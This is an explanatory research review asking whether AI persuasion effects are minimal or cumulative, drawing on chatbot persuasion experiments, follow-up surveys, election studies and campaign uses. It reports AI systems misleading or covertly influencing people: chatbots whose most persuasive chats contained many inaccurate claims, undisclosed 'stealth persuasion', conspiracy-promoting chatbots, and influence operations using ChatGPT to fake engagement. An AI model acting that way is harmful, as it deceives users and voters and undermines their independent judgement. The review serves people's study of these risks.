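# Does AI change minds little or slowly? Minimal-effects and cumulative readings of the persuasion evidence

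## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Researchers of AI persuasion study whether talking to a chatbot or reading AI-written text changes what people think, want and do. In most of their experiments, each participant talks to a chatbot once, about one subject, and answers survey questions immediately afterwards. Opinions do change in these experiments, but researchers disagree about what that implies for people who use a chatbot every day for years.

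Both sides can cite the same British experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had leading AI models argue for a UK policy proposal in text chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants' agreement with the proposal was 12.9 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale than that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. When the researchers asked participants the same questions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the chats, the gap had shrunk to 1.9 points.

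One conclusion is that AI has a weak effect on opinion. Paid, attentive participants talked with the chatbot for a quarter of an hour, yet most of the change was gone within a year. The other conclusion is that many conversations might together change opinion more than any single one could, if each has even a small lasting effect. Outside experiments, hundreds of millions of people hold such conversations with chatbots every week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave the question open and call for tests of whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects.

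### How a persuasion experiment measures an effect

A person who is asked twice in an hour whether the state should own the railways may give different answers even without talking to a chatbot. They may have thought about it more, got bored, or put the slider in a slightly different place. A simple before-and-after comparison would count all of these changes as the chatbot's effect.

Experimenters avoid this problem by splitting participants at random into a treatment group, which talks to the persuasive chatbot, and a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, and boredom or a news story that breaks during the study should affect both equally. The effect is the difference between the groups' average answers afterwards. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured it this way in three experiments with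 almost 77,000 participants, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In the 2026 experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the 12.9 points reflect the political argument and exclude any effect that chatting with an AI has on people's answers by itself.

An experiment's estimate can still be too high or too low by chance, because the experiment samples a limited number of people. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval around each effect, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect 95% of the time over many repetitions of the same experiment. The interval for the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up runs from 0.4 to 3.3. That range is wide for anyone interested in accumulation, since its top is about eight times its bottom.

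In the same follow-up, the remaining effect on people who had talked to human persuaders was 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. The interval includes zero, so the researchers report that they could no longer detect an effect. Their data would also fit a lasting shift of about a point, so they have not shown that the effect is zero.

### Percentage points and standard deviations

Suppose 1,000 people take part in an experiment, 500 in each group, and rate a policy from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the treatment group averages 60, so the effect is 10 points.

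Whether 10 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures roughly how far a typical answer lies from the group's average. If the SD is 25 points, the effect is 10 divided by 25, or 0.4 SD. Expressing effects in SDs lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

With groups of this size and spread, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 13 points, which is clear evidence of an effect. If the measured effect had been 1 point, the interval would have run from about −2 to 4, and the researchers would have reported no detectable effect. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many people, though researchers can also narrow it by taking each person's first answer into account. Small effects are therefore hard to detect without large samples, which is a problem when the dispute is about whether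 small effects add up.

Now suppose the question allows only yes or no, and 50% of the control group say yes, compared with 60% of the treatment group. This is also an effect of 10 percentage points, but here it means that ten more people in every hundred support the policy. On a yes/no question with an even split, the SD is 50 points, so the effect is 0.2 SD, half the earlier figure. The two kinds of percentage point are easy to confuse, but a shift along a scale can happen without any opponent becoming a supporter. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly against beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

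The conversion between SDs and points varies considerably across published results. In one arm of *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being instructed to persuade, and average belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 11.62 points on the scale, or 0.57 SD, implying a standard deviation of about 20 points. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, and equates this with 21 percentage points on a yes/no question. Kalla's effect is smaller in SDs but nearly twice as large in points.

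### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and behaviour

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that fares would fall if the state owned the railways. An attitude is how favourably the person judges something, such as state ownership. A preference is which option the person would choose over another, such as one party over another or cheaper trains over lower taxes. Behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a petition or voting.

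Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure attitudes, by asking how much people agree with a statement, though they sometimes measure beliefs. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that studies before mid-2026 typically recorded what people said they believed and left out behaviour and long-run preferences. Election experiments, however, recorded preferences between candidates, and Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift in the American experiment at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. Participants in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also reported their support for candidates who shared the chatbot's position, a measure of intention, which falls between attitude and behaviour.

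The choice of outcome matters because different outcomes don't always move together. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. When participants then wrote mock social media posts, the chatbots that had argued against the theory had a large effect on the posts, while those that had argued for it had very little. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and political behaviour, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite them as evidence that effects on the two can be uncorrelated. The conversation that most increases agreement with a cause may therefore not be the one that gets the most people to sign a petition for it.

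An agreement scale can also miss changes in people whose ratings stay the same. Someone may rate a policy at 70 before and after a chat but be less sure of that rating afterward. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. What people want can also change in ways that policy questions would not detect. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less.

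### Size, duration and repetition

"Does AI change minds?" combines three questions: how large the immediate effect is, how much of it lasts, and how further exposures change the total effect.

Single-exposure experiments, in which each person encounters the chatbot or message once, measure the size of an effect well. With a follow-up survey, they can also provide some evidence of how long it lasts. The usual measure of duration is retention, the share of the immediate effect that is still measurable later. Retention was 14% after five to ten months in the British follow-up, and between 36% and 42% after one month in the earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The two studies used different models and issues, so these figures are not points on a single decay curve.

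A second conversation with a chatbot might add as much as the first did, or it might go over arguments the person has already heard and add less. Accumulation is the growth of the total effect over repeated exposures, and saturation is the tendency of each further exposure to add less than the one before. Retention after a single chat does not show which will dominate. A view that slips back after every conversation can stay shifted for years if the conversations come often enough, and an effect that does not fade at all may never grow if later conversations contain nothing new.

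A single follow-up can even hide the difference between a small effect that lasts and a large one that fades. Here are two invented chatbots, with their effects in points on a 0–100 scale:

| | Straight after the chat | One month later | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, lasting effect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large, fading effect | 13 | 5 | 2 |

A researcher who surveyed people only at ten months would find an effect of 2 points in both cases and might conclude that the chatbots were equally persuasive. But the large effect could have changed the outcome of a vote held the week after the chat, and by month twenty it may have disappeared while the small one remains.

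Two measurements can't show whether a persuasive effect has stopped fading. A fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 could mean that the effect had levelled off within weeks, or that it was still shrinking towards zero at the time of the follow-up survey. The difference matters greatly for the cumulative argument, because lasting effects from many conversations can add up, whereas effects that keep shrinking limit what repetition can achieve. Telling the two apart takes at least a third measurement, and preferably several.

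Repetition also raises the problem of dose, meaning how much influence a person receives, measured by the number, length and strength of exposures. A study's duration is a poor measure of dose. For eight weeks, Kalla gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without announcing that aim. This method, called stealth persuasion, moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. A user who seldom brought up economic policy may have received only a few persuasive remarks over the eight weeks.

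Single conversations also vary in strength, so two people who have each had one conversation with an AI can have received very different doses. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted about 37 checkable factual claims per chat when the AI wrote freely and about 12 when they held it to human speed and message length. The restricted version moved opinion by 4.2 points less.

### The two readings

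On the minimal-effects reading, the evidence shows that AI has little real influence on opinions and preferences. Experiments find large effects because they use forced exposure, which means assigning people to receive a message they might never have chosen or noticed. Outside the laboratory, people seldom give a persuader that much attention, and what they do take in mostly fades. Tadepalli (2026) argues along these lines in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, traces the position to the work of the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, after which media researchers emphasized how little broadcasts and speeches change opinions directly.

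On the cumulative reading, the small effects of single exposures can build up with sustained use, so short tests understate AI's influence. A chatbot that someone consults every day, and that adapts to that person, can repeatedly renew or extend a shift too small for one experiment to detect. Badouard raises this worry about the French presidential election, wondering how many voters will wake on 18 April 2027, the day of the first round, and ask a chatbot whom to vote for, based on their conversations over the previous months.

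The cumulative reading also covers more than deliberate argument. Simon reserves the word "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, began his research with the broader question of whether AI's biases could eventually become our own, which could happen without anyone trying to persuade.

Supporters of the two readings can agree on every number from the single-exposure experiments and still disagree about repeated exposure. Those who favor the minimal-effects reading expect saturation and fading to limit the total effect, while those who favor the cumulative reading expect small effects to add up. They also disagree about how much eight weeks of use can show about eight years of it, and whether findings about television and advertising apply to AI that responds to the user. Another disagreement is over survey answers. A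 slow change in what someone wants may never register on an agreement scale, and some of the change that does register may be a demand effect, which arises when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

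## What one conversation with an AI changes, and how much of it lasts

The largest dataset on single conversations comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but 42,357 individuals took part, some more than once. In the main condition, participants discussed a political statement with an AI model for an average of nine minutes. The researchers used 19 models and 707 statements, balanced between left and right, so the results don't depend on a few topics on which people are easily persuaded.

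In the last of the three experiments, four commercial models moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points on the 0 to 100 scale. The weakest was the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the strongest was the March 2025 version. The two are probably the same size, so the gap of about 3 points most likely comes from the extra training OpenAI gave the later one.

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. Across the different instructions researchers gave the models, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

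To estimate how much these factors could do together, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the AI's claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Candidates and elections

Voters might be more attached to a candidate than to a position on rail ownership. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this in three national elections by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 American election, among more than 2,300 participants, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris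 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In the 2025 experiments, with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

The 3.9-point effect is smaller than the Canadian and Polish results, but according to Waldron it is roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, which implies about one point for a presidential advertisement. Americans may have changed their views less because they already knew a lot about the candidates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less well.

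Voting intentions changed as well. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher after a conversation with a chatbot supporting him than after one with a chatbot supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The two chatbots pushed people in opposite directions, so this difference overstates the effect of one chatbot. Among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, the share intending to vote for him rose by 5.0 percentage points from before the conversation. The equivalent gain for Harris in the United States was 2.1 points.

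Facts again accounted for much of the effect. Lin and colleagues report that the pro-Poilievre chatbot gained him 7.2 percentage points when they didn't restrict its arguments, and 2.5 when they told it to avoid facts and evidence.

### AI against trained human persuaders

How impressive a 10-point effect is depends partly on what a skilled person could do in the same few minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to world debating champions. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Three experiments measured agreement with UK policy proposals.

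| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | One week's notice, £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research, same prizes | 8.3 |
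| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI models shifted opinion by roughly 13 to 14 points. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some opponents would have switched without hearing any argument, so the gap between these figures is a better guide to the AI's persuasiveness than the 48% alone.

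Coaching let debaters reread their old conversations, see how far each one had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement of 1.0 point could easily have been due to chance. Slowing the AI down did much more to close the gap between it and the debaters. The slowed AI did about as well as the coached debaters, with a confidence interval for the difference of −1.7 to 1.6 points.

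This suggests that the AI is more persuasive because it delivers more material, and the number of checkable claims per conversation was closely correlated with persuasive effect for both human and AI persuaders. Participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

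### AI against campaign advertisements

Campaigns reach most voters through advertisements, so showing that AI can beat a debater in a chat window doesn't settle whether it adds much to what campaigns can already do. A group at Yale University compared chatbots with videos in two papers and reached different conclusions in each.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with short videos and found them about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, the chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, chosen because it had worked well in earlier research. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points. The second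 experiment, with 5,267 people, covered three issues and replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements did as well as the chatbot at winning people over, and slightly better on the full five-point agreement scale.

In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four newer models on 12,988 people for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and this time the chatbots were more persuasive than a video or an advertisement. On the tuition question, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, their effect was 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement.

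The minimum-wage comparison is the weaker of the two. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers took the advertisement's effect from the 2025 paper and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The unadjusted figure was 9.7 points, still below the chatbots' result. The tuition comparison doesn't have this problem, because the same experiment included both the chatbots and the video.

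On tuition, the videos had nearly the same effect in both papers, while the chatbots' effect rose from about 13 points to 20. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the rise to general improvements in AI. Newer models probably helped, but at least two other things changed between the papers.

One difference was the instructions. In 2025 the chatbots followed guidance, adapted from door-to-door canvassing, to build rapport, show vulnerability, acknowledge emotions and write at an eighth-grade level. In 2026 they received either a plain request to persuade or a request to do so with information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found that canvassing-style instructions made AI models less persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 258 and 281 in the first and second experiments of 2025.

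Nobody has varied the model, the instructions and the length one at a time in this setting, so the papers can't show how much each contributed. Instructions alone can have a large effect. Chen, Kalla and Le ran a further experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and no advertisement for comparison. GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 percentage points with the plain request and by 11.0 when told to rely on information. That 9.4-point difference is larger than the chatbots' lead over the video on tuition.

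The AI also had more of the participants' time than the videos did. The videos lasted a minute at most, while the median conversation ran to seven turns. Conversations of that length took about nine minutes in the British experiments. The advertisement may well have persuaded more per minute of attention. In 2025, when the two were equally persuasive, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for conventional methods. They added that conventional campaigning was much easier to expand.

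### Weeks and months later

All these figures come from people who had just finished a conversation or a video. Four of the research teams tested their participants again later, and all found that much of the effect had gone.

In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' work, 36% of the persuasive effect remained after one month on a set of ten issues, and 42% on a much broader set. Both figures come only from people who talked with GPT-4o in the first experiment and answered both surveys. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* gives a similar result for the election experiments, with roughly a third of the effect remaining after more than a month.

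Chen, Kalla and colleagues found slower fading. Five weeks after their first experiment, 3,412 participants answered again. The chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 points on the five-point scale, so 57% of it remained. The effect of the teacher's video had fallen from 0.349 to 0.196, so 56% remained. Both groups had heard the case for the same policy, which makes this a fairly clean test of whether persuasion by AI wears off differently. Over five weeks, the two effects faded at about the same rate.

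Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues carried out the longest of the large follow-ups in September 2026. They invited everyone back, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people from the three policy experiments rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments by filing a public plan in advance, but they did not preregister the follow-up. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so selective dropout is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups.

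The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). The researchers are more confident about this lead than about the size of either remaining effect, partly because relatively few of the original conversations were neutral and could serve as a baseline.

The retention figures are correspondingly rough. Dividing the ends of the AI's interval by 12.9 gives a range of 3% to 26%, and the human figure of 5% could also be as high as 26%. The estimates of 14% and 5% are therefore too imprecise to show that opinions changed by AI are nearly three times as durable. But the data do count against the prediction of some psychological theories that people return to their old view sooner when they have less chance to examine an argument. The AI's long, rapid messages left little time for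 examination, yet the researchers found no sign that its effects faded faster.

The effect of a conversation may fade quickly in the first weeks and much more slowly after that, a pattern that would fit both the one-month results and the 2026 follow-up. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, as the one-month results might suggest, only about 1% would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. The AI effect in the 2026 follow-up was larger than that. However, the two sets of results involve different models and issues, and the slower fading in the Yale experiment would be easier to reconcile with a steady decline.

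The effect on giving was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the charity experiment, when participants received a new £1 bonus and could again donate some of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI group gave an estimated 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. Because this was a new decision, some people may have felt they had already done their share.

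### Studies in which the effect lasted

A few studies report that much more of the effect lasts. The best known is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In it, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

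That sample is large enough to take seriously, so the effect probably lasted partly because of the subject. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence for a plot is false may not come across a new argument for the plot for a long time, whereas people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration in the news every week. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, retention figures for policy opinions don't apply to factual beliefs.

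Two small studies from 2026 concern moral judgement. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. For some scenarios, a chatbot then argued for a harsher view if the person's rating was below the midpoint and a more lenient one if it was above. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating where the chatbot had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 before the chat to 7.0 after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for a harsher view, which applied to only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

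The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the chat. The design also has a weakness, because a rating that is unusually high or low partly by chance tends to move back towards the middle next time, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing. The control scenarios might not reveal this drift, since their ratings averaged close to the midpoint and movements from the two ends could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule this explanation out, but a larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction of persuasion would be more convincing.

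Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, randomly assigned 124 participants to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from fixed moral rules and the other from the best overall consequences. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations (SD) in their inclination towards rules and by 0.98 SD in their inclination towards consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, so roughly 60% and 75% of the initial differences remained.

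The single session was intensive, with about 49 exchanges per person. At the follow-up two weeks later, participants answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough for people to forget their earlier answers, but some may have remembered them. Two weeks is also too short to tell us much about whether the effects last for months.

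The longest series of measurements after a single chat is in *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo in Canada. It used GPT-3.5, a weak model by later standards, to argue for legalizing the sale of kidneys in an exchange of about four minutes. People in the control group instead wrote a paragraph about their own position. Of the 632 participants, 499 answered again after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen.

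Four groups each heard a different kind of argument: an appeal to overall benefit, an appeal to moral duty, an appeal to emotion, or a story. After seven weeks, only the story still had a detectable effect on its own, but the four kinds combined still had one at eighteen weeks. Splitting 449 people into five groups leaves about 90 in each, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. The thesis is therefore poor evidence that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments, but better evidence that some effect can last four months. Sheen chose a subject that few people discuss, so, as with conspiracy theories, participants may have heard little afterwards to change their minds back.

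These results make it unsafe to assume that changes in every kind of belief fade at the same rate, but they don't overturn the larger studies of political opinion. In those studies, the immediate effect of a conversation with an AI can no longer be called small. It is larger than the effect of elite debaters and, in the most recent comparison, of a campaign video. The effect that remains months later is small, about 2 points in the only large follow-up to go beyond two months. That is still more than the roughly one point by which American presidential advertisements moved people who had just seen them, although views of famous candidates are harder to shift than views on policy.

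## The case that AI influence on opinions is weak

Someone who holds the minimal-effects reading can accept that a chatbot moves opinion by 13 points in a quarter of an hour. Their doubt is about how often such a conversation would take place if nobody were paying for it, and how much of its effect would survive everything else a voter hears. The argument has four premises:

1. Experiments force exposure, so they measure the effect on people who are already listening.
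2. Outside experiments, people seldom go to a chatbot for political argument, and seldom answer one that approaches them.
3. Rival messages offset one another. Both sides can use the same models, and voters also hear from friends, opponents and the news.
4. Prior views hold. People with settled opinions mostly keep them.

Tadepalli mainly argues that persuasion experiments force exposure to the AI's arguments. His subtitle reads, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, accepts a weaker version of the case. He counts deception, relationship-building and mass messaging as persuasion, and ranks current AI between the median person and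 the median professional at it. He would rank it higher on the experiments alone, but he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion he sees in the world.

The experiments give the fourth premise little support. In Britain, the most persuasive conversations moved initial opponents more than other people, and in their 2025 experiments Chen and colleagues found similar effects among opponents and everyone else. Tadepalli answers that people who volunteer for such a study probably don't hold their views very strongly. That may be right, but it would make the premise hard to test with volunteers.

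### Reach multiplied by effect

Chen and colleagues, Kalla among them, give the argument its most exact form. They take from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion has two steps: a voter must receive a message before they can accept it. That gives a simple multiplication:

*average effect on everyone targeted = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it*

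In an experiment, all the participants talk with the chatbot. To find out what share of people might do so elsewhere, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of a conversation from their first experiment, where support for in-state tuition was still up 5 percentage points about a month later. Multiplying this by the 0.9% of viewers who would have a conversation gives an average shift of 0.04 points among everyone who saw the advertisement. If 130 million American adults saw it, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and 57,000 would change sides. They call these people votes, but someone can change their mind about tuition fees and still vote for the same party.

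Their estimate that a chatbot wins votes more cheaply than a video advertisement depends on treating the two differently. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's experimental effect would survive on YouTube, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the video and 100% for the chatbot. Applying the same discount to both changes the result:

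| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Video, cost per vote | Chatbot, cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% | $7 | $343–529 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

If the same discount is applied to the video and the chatbot, the video is about 50 to 75 times cheaper. The chatbot's discount should probably be smaller, because someone who accepts an invitation and writes back is more attentive than someone waiting for a YouTube clip to start. Some discount is still warranted, because Chen and colleagues' comparison of transcripts found that their paid survey participants engaged with the chatbot more willingly than people who came through Meta. Their cost comparison therefore understates the case for the minimal-effects reading.

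### How many people bring politics to a chatbot

The multiplication gives a different result when voters start the conversation themselves. Polling presented at a campaign-technology event and published in Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) found that 15% of voters planned to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates. The 62% who planned to use Google search are also relevant, because Google now places AI summaries above its results.

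Fifteen percent is a minority, as the second premise requires, but it is about 17 times the share of people who accepted Chen and colleagues' offer of a dollar. The low response to that advertisement is therefore a poor guide to how many voters an assistant could reach.

The poll counts voters, though, and if most of them ask about a ballot once and use AI for other things the rest of the year, the share of conversations about politics must be much smaller. Asking about a candidate is also not a request to be persuaded. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), voters are using AI tools as nonpartisan researchers, in place of news coverage and voter guides. One Baltimore voter quoted by Higher Ground Labs had cut his ballot research from about 20 hours to one. Trust in AI was also limited, with about a third of voters trusting information from candidates more than information from AI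 and another third trusting neither.

### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns have tested the other route, in which the chatbot approaches the voter, on a large scale but without controls. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, inviting them to ask an AI assistant questions. The group said in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) that just over 10,000 replied, which is again 0.9%. If every reply had led to a conversation as persuasive as those in Chen and colleagues' simulation, the campaign would have gained about 500 votes, too few to change the result because Taylor won easily.

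Other campaigns had similar results. Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave a reply rate of 5% to 10%. But he also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per hundred. Both figures could be accurate if many replies did not lead to conversations, or if the company texted the same people several times.

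These rates are better evidence about text messages than about AI. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. So the model has had no chance to persuade the 99% who ignore the first text. One Ohio voter told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and that they made her "super, super annoyed". Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which ordinary campaign texts had only a small effect on whether people voted.

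CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used the chatbots to record what voters cared about, and only sometimes to change their minds. Santalucia estimated that 10% to 20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts.

### AI advertisements and the polls

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI as the 2026 midterms approached. Researchers who track political advertising had found 33 by May, with about $20 million spent on them. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) counted 164 by early September, with spending just under $80 million, and treats both figures as undercounts because no federal rule requires a disclaimer. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the total for the midterms at $187 million and attributes 90% of the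 advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups.

Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of a real person), won the Senate race in Texas. Tadepalli says the campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements had not been very effective. In Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Republican strategists were less definite, saying that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

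Nearly all the AI advertising came from one side, so AI advertising from the other side can't have cancelled it out. That makes the midterms a somewhat better test than an even contest would have been, but they test something different from what the persuasion experiments measured. An AI-generated advertisement is still a short video that cannot answer a viewer's objection, and there is little reason to expect it to persuade more people than a filmed one. The advertisements may not even have been meant to win over undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that the videos supporting Spencer Pratt, a Republican who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, mostly spread among people who already liked him. That can bring in money and followers without adding many votes in Los Angeles, and Pratt lost.

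Tadepalli gives more weight to the polls. He reasons that if AI messages had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, because the polls would have missed some of their late gains. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

An error of that size could hide considerable influence. Suppose the advertisements won Republicans one point, while mistakes about who would vote led pollsters to understate the Democrats by five. The published error would be four points, the same as if the advertisements had done nothing and the other mistakes had totaled four. The method also detects only late changes. If an assistant had been shifting its users' views since spring, those users would have given pollsters their new views in October, and the polls would have matched the result. If different assistants pushed people in different directions, the national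 totals might not change.

The election does count against a very large effect. If AI advertising had moved voters by ten points, even crude comparisons would probably have shown it. The midterms are therefore reasonable evidence against the claim Tadepalli disputes, that superhuman persuasion is already at work in politics. But we can't use them to distinguish a one-point effect from none.

### Covert influence operations

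The first AI-assisted influence operations that OpenAI reported spread little, even though governments that run fake accounts don't have to worry about disclosure rules or their reputation with voters. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

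Those ratings come from the start of the series, and models have improved a great deal since. They also cover only operations that OpenAI caught on its own service. An operation that passed for ordinary conversation would be harder to catch, though it seems unlikely that many have reached huge audiences without anyone noticing.

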